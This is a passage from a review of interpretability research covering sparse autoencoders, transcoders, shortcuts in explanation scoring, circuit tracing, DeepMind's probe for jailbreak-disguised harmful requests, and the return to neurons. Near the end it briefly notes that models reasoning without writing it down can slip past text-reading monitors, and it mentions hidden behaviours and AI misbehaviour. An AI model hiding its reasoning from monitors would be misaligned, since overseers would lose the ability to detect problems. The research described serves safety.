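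Measures that don't use an explanation may not agree with simulation scores either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on SAEs trained on image models. It adapted simulation scoring to images by using one model to caption each part of a picture and another to predict the latent's activity from the captions. Across 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset, these scores did not correlate strongly with reconstruction accuracy, the structure of the dictionary, or a measure of how similar a latent's images are. In a small user study, the adapted score correlated at 0.62 with human performance on 14 images. The captions discard visual detail, so a low score may reflect a poor caption rather than a latent that is hard to interpret. Still, the results don't support replacing human judgement with a measure that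 takes less effort.

### Similar scores for trained and random models

Paulo and colleagues checked that their scores drop for a bad SAE. An SAE with random weights had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, against 0.76 for a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the SAEs trained on the ordinary and random versions had similar fuzzing scores. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

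These results are compatible with SAEs finding something real, and Heap and colleagues did not claim otherwise. A random network still preserves structure in its input. A given word enters the network as the same vector each time it occurs, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word and an explainer can describe the latent correctly. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input vectors with fresh random noise at every token, the scores fell to about chance.

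They also found that token entropy does separate trained from random models. It is higher when a latent's activity is spread over more different tokens. In trained models it rose from early to late layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, whereas in random models it stayed low. Stability across training runs, which Gerasimov and colleagues measured, also separates trained from untrained models. A good fuzzing score is thus evidence that a latent follows something describable in the text, but not that the model learned it in training.

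### Shortcuts in fuzzing tests

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that some fuzzing tests can be passed without reading the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 stored tests of GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE explanations. The active texts were 17 tokens long and usually centred on the token where the latent was strongest. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive texts. The language models that had read the explanations were right 83.8% of the time. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in the inactive texts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 88%.

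This shortcut does not apply to the set-up that Paulo and colleagues published, which used 32-token texts with the active tokens in any position. But Chen found another shortcut in the current version of delphi, the software library Paulo's group released. Delphi marks the 25th token in every inactive text, but only about 4% of active texts have a mark there. A rule that rejects any text with that mark scores 97.8%. Chen did not test the version used for the published results.

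The scorers may not have used the shortcut. In the few Neuronpedia examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models seldom made the same mistake. Paulo and colleagues' own control is stronger evidence that their scorer didn't rely on it. When they gave the scorer random explanations, the median fuzzing score was 0.51, almost exactly chance. A scorer that relied on the position of the marks would have done well with any explanation.

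Chen found a second fault in the current library, which that control would not detect. For each latent, 10 of the 50 active texts in the test had already been given to the explainer, which could raise the correct explanation's score without affecting a random explanation's score.

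## Transcoders and the 2025 debate over sparse dictionaries

In January 2025, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, by Paulo and colleagues, recommended that researchers stop training SAEs on the outputs of feedforward networks and train transcoders on those networks instead. The proposal kept the large dictionary, the TopK rule and the written explanations, but changed the sparse network's training task. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would put less effort into SAEs, and it also had doubts about transcoders.

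### Predicting an output instead of copying it

An SAE trained on the output of a feedforward network learns to reproduce that output. It never receives the network's input, so its latents can describe what the network produced but not how it computed that. A transcoder receives the input and learns to predict the output. Its encoder vectors detect patterns in the input, and its decoder vectors represent what each pattern contributes to the output.

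Before the 2025 debate, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to study circuits, the chains of features that together produce a behaviour. They pointed out that an SAE latent is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing such a latent back through a feedforward network means accounting for all of those neurons, and the circuit can become too large to read. A transcoder replaces the whole feedforward network with a few active latents, which leaves much less to trace.

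Paulo and colleagues added a linear path from input to output, which was Belrose's idea. In the notation used for SAEs, the skip transcoder is

ŷ = D TopK(Ex + e) + Sx + d

Here x is the input to the feedforward network, ŷ is its predicted output, and S is a matrix trained along with the other parameters. Without the term Sx, the formula describes a plain transcoder.

The linear path makes up for a limitation of the sparse part. If k is 32, the sparse part can respond to changes in x along at most 32 directions as long as the same 32 latents stay active. In Pythia 160M, x has 768 dimensions, and a real feedforward network responds to changes along many more directions. The linear path has no such limit, so it can represent whatever part of the network's behaviour is the same linear function of every input. Paulo and colleagues believed that this leaves the latents free to represent the rest.

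But no latent or explanation covers what passes through S. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting S to future work, so an auditor who read every explanation in a skip transcoder would still miss part of what it computes.

### Better scores and lower loss

Paulo and colleagues compared the designs on four language models. The results for the smallest and the largest, with 32 active latents per token, were as follows:

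| Model | Sparse network | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.28 | 1.10% |
| Pythia 160M | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 0.46 | 1.23% |
| Pythia 160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.47 | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 0.35 | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.44 | 0.53% |

On Pythia, the plain transcoder's latents were much easier to explain than the SAE's, but inserting it into the model increased the loss slightly more. The skip transcoder was better than the SAE on both measures. With 64 active latents, the plain transcoder fell further behind on loss, with an increase of 1.46%, against 0.79% for the SAE and 0.59% for the skip transcoder. This is odd, because more active latents should make the output easier to predict, and the paper doesn't explain it. On Gemma,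 the skip transcoder scored only about four points higher than the SAE on fuzzing and detection, but its loss increase was a third as large.

The explanations of transcoder latents were also more accurate on texts that activated the latent weakly. This is an advantage because explanations of SAE latents often fit only the texts that activate the latent most strongly.

Still, most of the case for transcoders rests on explanation scores, which come from balanced tests and can hide many false positives. Paulo and colleagues scored about 500 latents per network, and only 50 for simulation, in models of up to 2 billion parameters. The higher scores also did not make the explanations precise enough to replace the latents. Paulo and Belrose's failed attempt to rewrite part of Pythia used a skip transcoder as its sparse network.

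Another problem is that a plain average of the scores gives a latent that is active on half of all tokens the same weight as one that is active on a handful. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) showed that this can change which design looks better. Its transcoders, whose latents are either on or off, matched or beat ordinary skip transcoders on average fuzzing scores, but often did worse when latents were weighted by how often they were active. The on-off design had produced some latents that were active very frequently and made little sense. Paulo and colleagues used the plain average to compare transcoders with SAEs, so the same check would be worth making there.

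Transcoders did no better than SAEs on feature absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for "starts with L", fails to activate where it should because a more specific latent, such as one for the word "lion", activates instead. Paulo and colleagues list absorption among the improvements in their introduction, but in their results they describe the two designs as similar and the measurements as noisy. They also ran no experiments on circuits, although they expected skip transcoders to be better at reconstructing them.

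### A test with known features

Explanation scores can't show whether a latent corresponds to something the model uses. In October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina tested this in *Sparse Transformer* with a language model whose parts they knew. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and applied TopK inside its feedforward networks, so that only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer were active for any token. Most of these neurons were easy to describe; one responded to the moral at the end of a story.

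Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents, and looked for the latent closest to each true neuron. The transcoder's decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the vectors that the neurons add to the model, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. The transcoder also scored higher in the other four configurations, which varied the number of active latents and the sparsity rule.

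The SAE failed even though the conditions suited it well. Every target output was exactly a sum of eight vectors from a fixed set, and the SAE's dictionary was the right size to hold that set. The SAE learned a different dictionary that still reconstructed the outputs closely, with a normalised error of 0.038. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had found a similar result with synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

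The result supports the conjecture that transcoders learn latents closer to the model's own mechanism, for which Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and colleagues. It doesn't show that transcoders find the right features in ordinary models, because this model's feedforward networks have nearly the same form as a transcoder. Changing the sparsity rule made the match less exact but did not remove the resemblance. The similarity of 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees, is also barely above the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required to count two latents as the same, so many of the true neurons probably had no match by that standard.

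### Transcoders in circuit tracing

Transcoders found their main use in circuit research. In March, Anthropic (2025) published a method for tracing circuits that uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and writes to all the later ones. The method produces an attribution graph, a map of how the latents active on a particular prompt influence one another and the next word. Anthropic researchers had been among the first to propose transcoders, so there is no reason to credit Paulo's paper for the decision to use them.

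Other groups soon built their own versions. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode described the results in a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, which Paulo co-authored. By then, users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs. For instance, a graph of Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" showed latents for Texas, followed by latents that promote "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

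The section on transcoder design, which Paulo co-wrote, tested the expectation about skip transcoders. Its main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the model's output that the graph can trace back to the prompt rather than to error terms, which stand for whatever the transcoders failed to predict. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones but not higher replacement scores. The report suggests that the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers. It concludes that skip transcoders are not "a clear improvement over standard PLTs" (transcoders that each cover one layer).

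That conclusion is limited because the GPT-2 transcoders were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with 8 billion in the original paper, and because the linear path helped on balance on Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders did better than either type on both models. Still, skip transcoders' lower loss than plain ones was evidently not a reliable guide to how well they would work in circuits.

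Lindsey and colleagues also found a problem that measuring loss would not reveal. Earlier research had presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition showed no sign of this method and instead contained separate latents for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. A transcoder can therefore give the right output on each prompt while misrepresenting the model's general method. In many other graphs, error terms were so common that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

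### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, they should make something possible that simpler methods did not.

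The simpler method was a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction in the model's activations from labelled examples. The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets with different jailbreaks. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A probe that used the best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples well. A probe that used about 20 latents could fit them well, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

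The team had predicted the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

As a control, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Performance dropped by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions therefore did not faithfully preserve all the information about harmful intent.

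Kantamneni and Engels (2025) ran a broader study of the same kind, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and chose conditions that might favor SAEs: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar test examples. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the researchers said they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. They also warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. This matters for transcoders too, because lower loss was half of the argument for the skip version.

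Smith and colleagues did not treat their own experiment as decisive, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. They gave more weight to the similar results accumulating from other groups, on unlearning and steering as well as probing, and to the shortage of convincing successes. They wrote that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon". The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

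The post cites Paulo's work for the standard way of scoring explanations. The flaws it names are absorption, poor sensitivity and weak activations that make no sense. It does not give disagreement between seeds as a reason for the decision. The team agrees with Paulo and Belrose that SAEs are far from finding a canonical set of concepts, but that was not its objection, because it would have accepted an imperfect approximation that worked on practical tasks.

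In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader shift over the previous year, from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to work that tries to solve safety problems directly and measures progress by experiment.

### SAEs as tools for discovery

The best defence of SAEs is that these were the wrong tests. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know which concept to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the mechanisms inside models are often too surprising to guess, so researchers need unsupervised methods such as SAEs and transcoders to generate hypotheses, which probes and interventions can then check. Neel Nanda is an author of both their report and the DeepMind post, so calling this a debate overstates the disagreement.

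In DeepMind's own project, for example, Smith and colleagues noticed while building their dataset that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a latent for question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by learning that difference alone. The team corrected the data, which probably also improved the linear probe.

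Even this advantage may not be unique to SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels obtained similar results by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary linear probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that, given more time, they might have found the fault without an SAE.

Some of the unreliability that Paulo measured is acceptable when SAEs are used this way, to find hypotheses. If a latent suggests a hypothesis that later experiments confirm, it hardly matters whether another seed would have produced the same latent. The seed does matter when a search finds nothing, because a different run might have found something. SAEs are therefore still useful as a source of leads, but the lack of a latent for a concept doesn't show that the model doesn't represent it.

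### The return to neurons

By late 2026, the alternative attracting the most attention was to do without a learned dictionary. Cammarata argues that training a second network to untangle the first made sense only if the first was tangled, and that the classic evidence of tangling was misread. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

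Tigges and colleagues make the corresponding case for a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and object to studying a model "through a learned proxy". When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the comparison passages were random text, and that test is as easy for neurons as for SAE latents. In a harder test with more encouraging results, they removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. The predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active.

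The sparsity result looks less favourable across a range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number of neurons needed grew about twentyfold, so a person interpreting the largest model would have far more neurons to examine.

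Shone and Dunlap, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, answer three older objections to interpreting neurons: that they respond to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. None of these objections concerns random seeds. Shone and Dunlap also address the poor quality of neuron explanations, which was one reason researchers had given up on neurons. They reply that the usual descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

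Neurons, like SAEs, do not always outperform other methods in practical tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Anthropic's own team has also moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how they interact, as Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so monitors that read only text may miss problems, and recent misbehaviour by AI systems has created a need to investigate its causes. Lindsey does not list seed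 dependence or the quality of explanations as a reason.

Paulo and Belrose's experiments are easier to trace in the research literature than in these decisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, treats instability across seeds as one of the standard failure modes of SAEs. The seed experiments also have one direct link to the return to neurons. Tigges and colleagues cite, as part of the work they set out to continue, a study by Shabalin and Piotrowski that applied Paulo and Belrose's matching test to transcoders.
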